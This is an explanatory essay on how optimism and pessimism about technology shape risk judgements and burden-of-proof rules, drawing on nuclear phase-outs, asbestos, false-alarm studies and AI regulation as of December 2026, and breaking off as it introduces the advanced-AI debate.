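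The 1986 Chernobyl explosion spread fallout over parts of Sweden. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that opposition to nuclear power rose in the affected areas, and that the change came from voters who followed local media closely. News coverage may have kept the accident in their minds, and it may also have informed them about real contamination. People who were already worried may also have read more about it.

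### What replaced the reactors

People who fear a new technology can also misjudge its risk by counting its harms and ignoring the harms of whatever would be used instead. The best evidence comes from nuclear power, because two rich countries closed reactors after the same accident and economists have studied what followed.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactor cores melted. About 150,000 people left the area, many of them old and some straight from hospitals and nursing homes. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, reports an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, but its count includes people who fled the earthquake and the tsunami. Radiation has killed far fewer. Japan's government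 has accepted that radiation caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, and in 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected about 130 eventual deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

Leaving was not necessarily nine times as dangerous as staying, because the projection of 130 deaths takes the evacuation into account. The 1,232 deaths should instead be compared with the deaths that the evacuation prevented. Officials also had to decide whether to evacuate people before they knew how much radiation would escape. Opponents of nuclear power can blame the 1,232 deaths on the reactors, while supporters can blame them on an excessive fear of radiation.

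By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its nuclear reactors. Replacing their output with imported fossil fuel raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in regions that had relied on nuclear power, and by much less in regions that had not. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell et al., 2021) compares deaths at given temperatures in 21 cities as prices changed. It finds that higher prices made very cold weather deadlier, apparently because people heated their homes less, and estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

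He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimated a much larger number, nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. They studied the government's electricity-saving campaigns, which set targets of up to 15% and asked people to keep air conditioners at 28°C. Deaths rose most where the targets were highest, mainly on very hot days. Prices explained only about 10–30% of the fall in electricity use, which may be why Neidell and colleagues, who looked only at prices, found no extra deaths in the heat.

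Not all of these deaths can be blamed on fear of nuclear power. Closing some reactors for inspection was prudent after a meltdown, and the government could have urged offices to save electricity while telling old people to keep cool.

Air pollution adds to the total, but how much depends on what one assumes Japan would otherwise have done. Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, calculate that the two countries could have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power instead of nuclear. They divided estimated deaths from coal plants' pollution by the electricity those plants produced, which gave 12 deaths per terawatt-hour in Japan (range 6 to 15.6) and 14 in Germany (7 to 18.2). A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

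The 28,000 includes deaths from coal plants that were already running. The extra fuel that Japan burned gives a much smaller figure. Over those seven years the country generated a net 155 more terawatt-hours from coal than it would have at the 2010 rate, and 633 more from gas, which kills about 0.77 people per terawatt-hour:

155 × 12 + 633 × 0.77 ≈ 2,350 deaths

with a range of about 1,200 to 3,100. The larger number answers the question of what the best policy would have saved, and the smaller one the question of what the change of fuel did.

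Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and its last reactors in 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records to train a machine-learning model that predicts each power plant's output under given conditions, then ran it as if the closed reactors were still working. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. A 2019 draft of the paper put the extra deaths at about 1,100 a year. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or fewer than 500 a year.

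Jarvis concludes that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident greatly to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years with two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. To justify even the lowest estimate of the annual cost, an accident would have to do damage worth

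€3 billion / 0.001 = €3 trillion

which is about 20 times the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Two accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely. At the 95% upper bound it would be about 3.6 times as high, and the damage required would fall to around €830 billion, still more than five times the Japanese figure.

### What deaths per unit of energy leave out

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, has compiled worldwide death rates from accidents and air pollution.

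| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The coal figure is higher than those for Japan and Germany because many countries have dirtier plants or more people living downwind. The differences between wind, nuclear and solar power are too small to mean much.

Critics reply that such rates cannot capture rare, very large accidents. Nearly all of the figure for hydropower, for example, comes from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people by Ritchie's count. Before then, hydropower would have looked about as safe as wind does now.

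The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it counts only 433 deaths from Chernobyl. A 2006 report by the environmental group Greenpeace projected about 93,000 fatal cancers from that accident. Reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours, so counting all of those deaths would raise the rate to nearly 1 death per terawatt-hour, more than 30 times the figure in the table but still well below the rate for gas. Nuclear power would have to have killed about 2.5 million people to match the rate for coal.

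Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, is a harder problem for the comparison. If civilian nuclear power added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people, it would cause an expected 10,000 deaths a year. Reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, so this would add about 3.7 deaths per terawatt-hour, enough to make nuclear power look worse than gas. Nobody can measure that probability, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. But proliferation is a much stronger objection to selling enrichment technology to new countries than to running old reactors in Germany, which has renounced nuclear weapons.

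Spent nuclear fuel has killed hardly anyone so far, but it stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and a count of past deaths doesn't measure the risk of a leak in the distant future. The table also leaves out deaths from climate change caused by fossil fuels.

A critic could also say that she wants to replace reactors with wind turbines, not coal plants. On the figures above, that switch would cause almost no extra deaths. But while coal plants are still running, a new turbine can replace either coal or nuclear power, and the air gets cleaner only if it replaces coal.

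Fear of an accident may have made nuclear power more dangerous. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that delays to new plants after the 1986 accident kept older, less safe ones in use for longer. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that construction slowed most in democracies. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they estimate that the slowdown led to 389 fewer plants over 38 years and the loss of more than 318 million years of life. These totals assume that the earlier growth in construction would have continued, although rising costs had already led American companies to cancel many reactors before Chernobyl. Fear was also not the only cause of the slowdown. After the accident, fossil-fuel interests gave more to candidates for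 the US Congress, and their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power.

### Modified crops and new media

Opponents of genetically modified crops often make the same one-sided comparison. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that eating the approved crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Plant breeders have also created thousands of varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which changes genes much less predictably, and most countries allow these varieties to be sold without special tests. Anyone who fears unforeseen genetic changes has at least as much reason to fear them. This comparison doesn't rebut other objections. The academies confirmed that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers, and feeding trials can't settle who should control the seed supply.

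New media have alarmed people even more regularly. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes four stages. People worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

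| Medium | Evidence of harm | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and film crime dramas, 1940s | Children who consumed more were more nervous and slept worse | Nervous children may have been more drawn to them |
| Comic books, 1950s | A psychiatrist blamed them for the problems of children he had seen | A historian later found that he had altered his evidence |
| Television, from the 1950s | A US task force called its violence a major contributor to violence in society | Important earlier research had found no rise in aggression |
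| Social media, from the 2000s | Students' mental health worsened slightly as Facebook reached their colleges | Technology use explains very little of the variation in young people's well-being |

The evidence on social media is the best of the four. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. They compared American colleges that gained access at different times, which helps separate Facebook's effect from other changes in students' lives. Orben's own analyses suggest a much weaker link. According to Future, a magazine owned by an investment firm, she found that technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in young people's well-being. That is a correlation of at most about 0.07, though this average could conceal serious harm to a small group.

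Orben traces these panics partly to technological determinism, since both hopes and fears often assume that a technology affects everyone in the same way. A determinist can therefore be as prone to panic as to complacency. Orben cites a survey in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

This history is weaker evidence than it seems when people cite it to argue that fear of AI is exaggerated. On Orben's account, the worry about radio faded because people moved on to television, not because anyone had shown radio to be harmless. Her examples are also all media, and a list that included cigarettes, asbestos and leaded petrol would make past alarms look much more justified.

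### Warnings that people heeded

A correct warning can later look false if people act on it and prevent the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Countries phased the chemicals out, and most people never noticed any harm. In a NASA-led simulation published in 2009, unchecked growth in the use of these chemicals destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

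The year 2000 date fault is more disputed. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics point out that many small businesses and whole countries had done little to prepare and were fine too. This comparison is useful because it shows what happened to those who ignored the warning. But the unprepared businesses and countries may have had fewer old systems, or used software that other people had already corrected. The fault did harm people in Sheffield, England, where it caused a hospital computer to miscalculate mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The US Senate's final report concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis, though they may have cost 30% more than necessary.

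The quiet New Year of 2000 was, by itself, almost no evidence about whether the Y2K bug had been a real danger. Suppose the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing a crisis if the danger was real. A quiet night was then 90% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was imaginary, so it favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1. Anyone who counts false alarms in regulation has the same difficulty whenever the regulator acted, because the action may have prevented the harm.

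The record is also incomplete for the largest dangers, because nobody would be here to record the mistake if a technology had ended civilisation. People who look back will therefore always find that earlier warnings of the end were wrong. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this can lead people to underestimate such risks. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for it, because a safer world is also more likely to contain people who can look back. The argument does not show that any particular danger is high, but it does make near misses more valuable as evidence, because people survive to report them. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

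### Reversing the result

Enthusiasts and alarmists can both check themselves by asking whether evidence of the same quality would have persuaded them if it had pointed the other way. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this method on supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it does not. Some participants, asked only to be as objective and unbiased as possible, still thought better of the study that agreed with them, and the two sides' opinions moved further apart. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this largely removed the bias.

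Researchers estimated both the 130 deaths expected from Fukushima's radiation and the thousands of deaths from German coal smoke by combining a small increase in exposure, a large population and an estimate of how many deaths each unit of exposure causes. Nobody can identify the individual victims in either case. An opponent of nuclear power who accepts the radiation deaths but dismisses the coal deaths as mere modelling is applying two standards, and so is a supporter who doubts that low doses of radiation kill anyone but never asks whether low doses of soot do.

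A regulator can judge all evidence by one standard and still act on a weak suspicion when a missed hazard would be far worse than a false alarm. But if she accepts a small, uncontrolled study that finds harm, she cannot reject one that finds no harm merely because it is small and uncontrolled.

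## How attitudes become rules about who must prove safety

Regulators often have to decide before anyone knows whether a technology is dangerous, so the law needs a rule for cases of doubt. It can allow a technology until someone shows that it is harmful, or forbid it until someone shows that it is safe. Lawmakers usually choose between these defaults before they know which products the law will cover, so they rely mostly on what they expect of new technology in general. Optimists tend to choose the first default, and pessimists the second.

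Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production determines who has to gather the evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A law can assign them to different parties, for instance by making a company test its product but requiring the government to prove danger before banning it.

### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the optimist's default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), under which both burdens fall on whoever wants to restrict a new technology.

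Thierer's main argument is that people learn to make a technology safer by using it and making mistakes, so a rule that prevents the mistakes also prevents the learning. He takes this point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who added that old hazards keep doing harm if nobody is allowed to try a replacement. Thierer also thinks that people adapt to new technology better than critics expect, through new habits, education and ordinary lawsuits. He also worries that people don't notice the loss of benefits they never received. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. Any customers who would have learned something useful from it do not know that they missed it.

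Thierer does accept some precaution. Governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, and he thinks similar rules might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

Two of these conditions are hard to defend. The condition that harm be highly probable conflicts with the first section's rule for comparing error costs, under which a catastrophe 999 times as bad as the lost benefits justifies precaution at a probability of 1 in 1,000. The condition that harm be immediate would have excluded asbestos, which usually takes decades to kill. Thierer's default works best where mistakes are small and show up quickly, as they do in much consumer software.

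### Weak precaution, strong precaution and licensing

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) uses two declarations to illustrate the weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement of 1992, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This version is weak because it lets a government act on incomplete evidence without making developers prove anything. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is strong because it adds that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

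Sunstein also quotes a finer division by the lawyer Richard Stewart, whose four versions demand progressively more:

- regulators may act although the evidence is uncertain;
- regulators should keep an activity some way below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm;
- developers must use the best available safety technology unless they show that there is no appreciable risk;
- developers may not proceed at all unless they show that there is no appreciable risk.

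In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, Applegate traces precautionary rules to the judgement that new technologies will create novel, severe and irreversible harms unless someone reviews them first. These rules therefore write a pessimistic assumption about technology into law.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) shows that American law has used strong precaution for decades in the form of licensing, although the idea sounds foreign to many Americans. A company must test a new drug and persuade the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. Pesticide makers, hazardous-waste sites and large sources of air pollution also need approval first.

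Drug licensing in the United States grew out of a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the product for toxicity because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, and Congress required safety reviews the following year. But an application to sell a drug took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a new drug now cannot be sold until the FDA approves it.

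Congress chose nearly the opposite rule for industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and Sachs blames this requirement for the lack of basic toxicity data on most industrial chemicals. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before a company may sell it.

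A country's general attitude to technology explains only part of its law. Sunstein notes that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in donated blood.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Regulation creates risks too. If the FDA approves a drug early, the drug may poison people, but if the agency waits for more tests, patients may die waiting for it. Banning genetically modified crops may protect ecosystems but leave more people hungry. Every option carries a possible risk, so a principle that forbids possible risks forbids every option, including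 doing nothing.

People still find the precautionary principle useful, Sunstein thinks, because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and remember vivid dangers best. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, or overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere, as in the closure of nuclear reactors while coal plants kept running.

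Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle more extreme than the Wingspread Declaration. As Sachs defines it, strong precaution applies to serious threats and creates a presumption that a developer can overcome. It does not demand zero risk, and it can include a cost-benefit test if the developer has to show that the benefits exceed the costs. He adds that licensing does not cause paralysis, since the United States built the world's most innovative drug industry under it.

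The drug industry's success shows that licensing is workable, but not that the FDA strikes the right balance, because profits do not measure how many patients died waiting for a drug. Sachs does answer the charge of incoherence. A law requiring new drugs to wait for approval is clear about what it requires, because it applies to selling drugs and not to delaying them.

But Sunstein objects to that asymmetry because nobody has to prove that the delay is safe. The precautionary principle alone cannot justify the asymmetry. Somebody has to compare the harm from the two errors separately for drugs, crops and reactors. Sachs accepts that strong precaution should not govern every risk, and Sunstein approves of European Commission guidance from 2000 that calls for weighing the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. They still disagree mainly about who should lose when that comparison is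 inconclusive.

One way to avoid the paralysis is to treat precaution as a procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes rules for deciding what to do, principles about what to believe, and procedural frameworks. A requirement that a developer investigate certain dangers before release forbids neither release nor refusal. The investigation takes time and money, so the requirement is worth imposing only if the findings could change the decision.

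### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulation is hard to time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people do not know its effects well enough to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, factories, laws and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

When American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, relatively few engines depended on it, but nobody had good evidence about what small amounts of lead in the air would do to millions of children. By the 1970s that evidence was accumulating, but most of the world's cars and refineries relied on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

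Permissionless innovation assumes that it will still be practical to correct mistakes later. Strong precaution assumes that people can learn enough early on to make a good decision. Either assumption can be wrong. In *Emerging technologies and risk*, Szerszynski argues that calculating risk helps little when experts may not have identified how harm could occur, and that they should then proceed with precaution. His examples include chlorofluorocarbons, but a cautious regulator in 1930 would probably have approved them, because they were neither flammable nor toxic, unlike the refrigerants they replaced, and nobody knew to check their effect on ozone.

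Collingridge advised people to keep their decisions correctable. Where possible, they should choose technologies whose faults they can detect quickly and fix cheaply, and avoid depending on a single one. People can follow this advice without agreeing on how dangerous a technology is, but someone must preserve alternatives while the favoured technology is doing well.

### What a test is worth

People who disagree about a risk may still agree to investigate it. Suppose that releasing a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and costs 190 if it is harmful, while refusing it is worth 0. If p is the chance of harm, release pays only when

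10(1 − p) > 190p, so p < 10 / 200 = 5%

An optimist who puts the chance at 2% expects to gain 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 = 6.0, so she releases. A pessimist who puts it at 10% expects to lose 10, so he refuses.

Now suppose that a test catches 80% of harmful technologies and passes 90% of safe ones, and that they release the technology only if it passes. The optimist's expected gain becomes

0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 190 = 8.06

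| | Chance of harm | Release untested | Refuse | Test first | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2% | 6.0 | 0 | 8.06 | about 2.1 |
| Pessimist | 10% | −10.0 | 0 | 4.30 | 4.3 |

Both should pay for the test if it costs less than 2.1. It is worth more to the pessimist because it gives him a chance of benefits he would otherwise forgo, while the optimist mainly gains protection against a mistake. They will also agree about what to do once they see the result. After a pass, the optimist puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and the pessimist at 2.4%, both below the 5% threshold. After a failure, they put it at 14% and 47%, both above it.

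This agreement holds only for people whose initial estimate of the risk is between about 0.7% and 19%. Someone below that range would release the technology even if it failed the test, and someone above it would refuse it even if it passed. Strong attitudes therefore do the most damage when they make people so certain that no available evidence could change their decision.

A developer may also have less reason to test than society has. Suppose the optimist is a company that keeps the whole benefit but would pay for only a tenth of the harm, or 19. Releasing at once is worth 9.42 to the company, while testing first is worth 8.74 even if the test is free, so the company would skip it. A law can correct this by requiring the company to test or, if the company has enough money, by making it pay for all the harm it causes.

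The example treats a technology as either harmful or safe, but National Academies authors point out that real problems are seldom so clear-cut. Besides approving or banning a product, regulators can limit the dose, restrict who may use it or require a warning label.

### When harm is irreversible

So far the options have been to release the technology now, test it, or refuse it for good. Another is to wait. Suppose a year's study would show for certain whether the technology is harmful, and waiting would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. Suppose also that, if the harm is reversible, people can stop it after a tenth of the damage, so the loss is 19 instead of 190.

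| | Release now, irreversible harm | Release now, reversible harm | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 6.0 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Pessimist | −10.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

If the harm is reversible, the optimist should release the technology at once and watch for trouble. If the harm is irreversible, she should wait to keep both options open, even though she still thinks the technology is 98% likely to be safe and expects a gain from immediate release.

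This argument depends on learning something during the year. If only widespread use can reveal the effects, waiting merely postpones the risk, and a small trial is better. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug is approved.

A larger harm also makes the test less useful. If the harm were a million instead of 190, release would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 1 in 100,000. The optimist's estimate after a passed test, 0.5%, is about 450 times too high, so passing a test that misses one harmful technology in five would no longer justify release. Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They think the benefits of past technologies have greatly outweighed the harms, but argue that when humanity's survival is at risk, much more certainty is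 needed that people have taken every reasonable precaution.

A case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a technology that would be hard to stop using. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but if people came to rely on this and then stopped suddenly, temperatures might rise catastrophically fast.

### A century of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines whether governments could have acted sooner on 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope.

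In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory, and a London doctor told a government committee about a patient whose lungs were full of asbestos fibres. The committee did not add asbestos disease to the list of diseases for which workers could claim compensation. By 1918 some American insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers.

Britain began a proper study of asbestos workers only in the late 1920s. Edward Merewether and Charles Price examined 363 workers and found lung scarring in about a quarter of them, and in most of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. In 1931 the government required factories to control dust. The rules did not protect most people who used the finished products, such as shipyard workers and builders, and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone.

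The link between asbestos and cancer took longer to establish. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked in the dustiest parts of one factory for at least 20 years had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Several of their patients had only lived near the mines. Britain banned white asbestos, the last common type, in 1999, which was 101 years after Deane's report.

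Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, so the ban could not prevent deaths from past exposure. That year Julian Peto and colleagues projected that the disease would kill about 250,000 men in western Europe over the following 35 years.

In the United States, the regulator's burden of proof delayed a ban on asbestos even after the danger was beyond dispute. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 after ten years of work, but in 1991 a court overturned most of the ban, ruling that the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

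Asbestos insulated pipes and slowed fires, but the agency explains why such benefits can count for too much. Prevention usually has tangible, immediate costs, and it is clear who will pay them. The harm from failing to act is vaguer, comes later and falls on people who may not know they are at risk. In 1906, for example, a factory owner could calculate the price of a ventilation system, but nobody could name the workers it would save.

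The case cannot show how often a warning like Deane's turns out to be right. The agency chose hazards it already knew were real, so an inspector who had worried needlessly about some other dust would not be in the report.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 report asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then searched for such examples, and the agency published an updated account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in its second volume in 2013. The update counts a case as a false alarm only if a government regulated a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The researchers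 collected 88 cases that others had called false alarms, mostly from a few books and reports critical of regulation.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
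| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was the American campaign in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution" and vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people.

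The 1976 flu vaccination campaign illustrates Sunstein's objection, since precaution against the flu meant taking a risk with the vaccine. One adviser had suggested an alternative that could be corrected later, which was to make the vaccine but store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Supporters of immediate vaccination answered that distributing it would take too long once people were falling ill, which was a reasonable fear at the time.

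Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study called many risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and uncertain statistical associations as causes, which could hide false alarms.

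The undecided cases matter even more. The review settled 32 cases as either real or false, and 4 of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all 32 undecided risks proved real, false alarms would make up only 4 of 64 cases, or 6%. If they all proved imaginary, the share would rise to 36 of 64, or 56%. The review also puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an alarm was false. Evidence that something is harmless is hard to get, so this rule alone would keep the count of false alarms low.

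The conclusion is also limited because the researchers drew their cases from a list of critics' complaints. The cases suggest that the critics were often wrong, but they do not establish what share of all regulations were needless. Comparing the four false alarms from that list with the agency's missed hazards would also be misleading, because the agency selected those hazards for having been missed.

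The sociologist Allan Mazur started with a less selective list of 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had collected by 1977. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he used later knowledge to judge whether the warnings were valid, and found 18 valid warnings and 13 false alarms (42%). With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms among such warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. Mazur counted public warnings whether or not governments acted on them, so his figure does not directly contradict the other review, but it suggests that false alarms are common enough to need attention.

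Precaution can be justified even when many warnings are false alarms. In the worked example, release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 5%, and 58% of the warnings Mazur studied were valid. But a warning may justify a month of tests without justifying a permanent ban. Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were more often valid than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount of press coverage warnings received was unrelated to whether they were valid.

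### AI law in December 2026

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer describes AI governance as a choice between a red light and a green light, with many hybrids in between. As of December 2026, the laws in force on both sides of the Atlantic are hybrids.

The European Union's AI Act sets different defaults for different kinds of AI. It bans a few uses, which since 2 December have included apps that create fake nude images of real people. Lawmakers decided that the harm from these uses outweighs any benefit, so developers cannot get permission by proving that a product is safe.

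General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need no licence. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers therefore have to produce evidence, but the Commission has to justify any restriction. This arrangement depends on the Commission noticing a danger while it can still act. Collingridge would have doubted that it could still act once thousands of businesses depended on a model. Nor can anyone recall a model after the public has downloaded its weights.

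The Act comes closest to strong precaution for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run medical devices. Developers will have to show that these systems meet safety requirements before selling them, although in many cases they may do the assessment themselves. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

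The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Until the duties begin, people who are harmed must rely mostly on older laws, such as those against discrimination. The delay is reasonable if harms in the meantime are small or easy to repair. But harms from hiring software may be hard even to detect, since rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

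In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, so on paper a company can decline and still release its model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework is less voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw this happen may well treat the government's approval as necessary.

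| Rule | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if doubt remains | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developer | Mostly the Commission | Regulators can correct problems after release |
| EU, high-risk uses, once the duties begin | Developer | Developer | Problems are cheaper to prevent than to repair |
| EU, high-risk uses, until then | Mostly whoever claims harm | Mostly whoever claims harm | Harm during the delay will be tolerable |
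| US framework on paper | Government, with the developer's cooperation | Government | Companies will cooperate and act on warnings |
| US framework in practice, on Lawfare's account | Developer and government | Developer | Officials can recognise a dangerous model in time |

The American outcome is surprising because the administration began in January 2025 by revoking its predecessor's order on AI safety, saying this would remove barriers to innovation. According to the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir warned in 2021 of growing hostility to precaution among AI policymakers in the United States and Britain, some of whom presented precaution as Luddism. Officials who generally dislike precaution may still want a gate when a particular model frightens them or when they see it as a national security issue.

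If Lawfare is right, the system is stricter than the official description but lacks much of what makes drug licensing workable. A drug company knows what it must show, because Congress and the FDA have published the requirements, and it can challenge a refusal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the AI framework. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know what evidence would be enough, and outsiders cannot estimate how many dangerous models a 30-day review would catch or how many safe ones it would delay, the two figures that determined the value of the test in the worked example.

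## How these attitudes divide the debate over advanced AI

Lawmakers who write rules for AI take advice from people who expect it to cure most diseases and from people who expect it to kill everyone. Participants in this debate disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, whether people can control it, and whether anyone can slow its development.

| Position | How capable will AI become? | Can people control it? | Can anyone slow it? |
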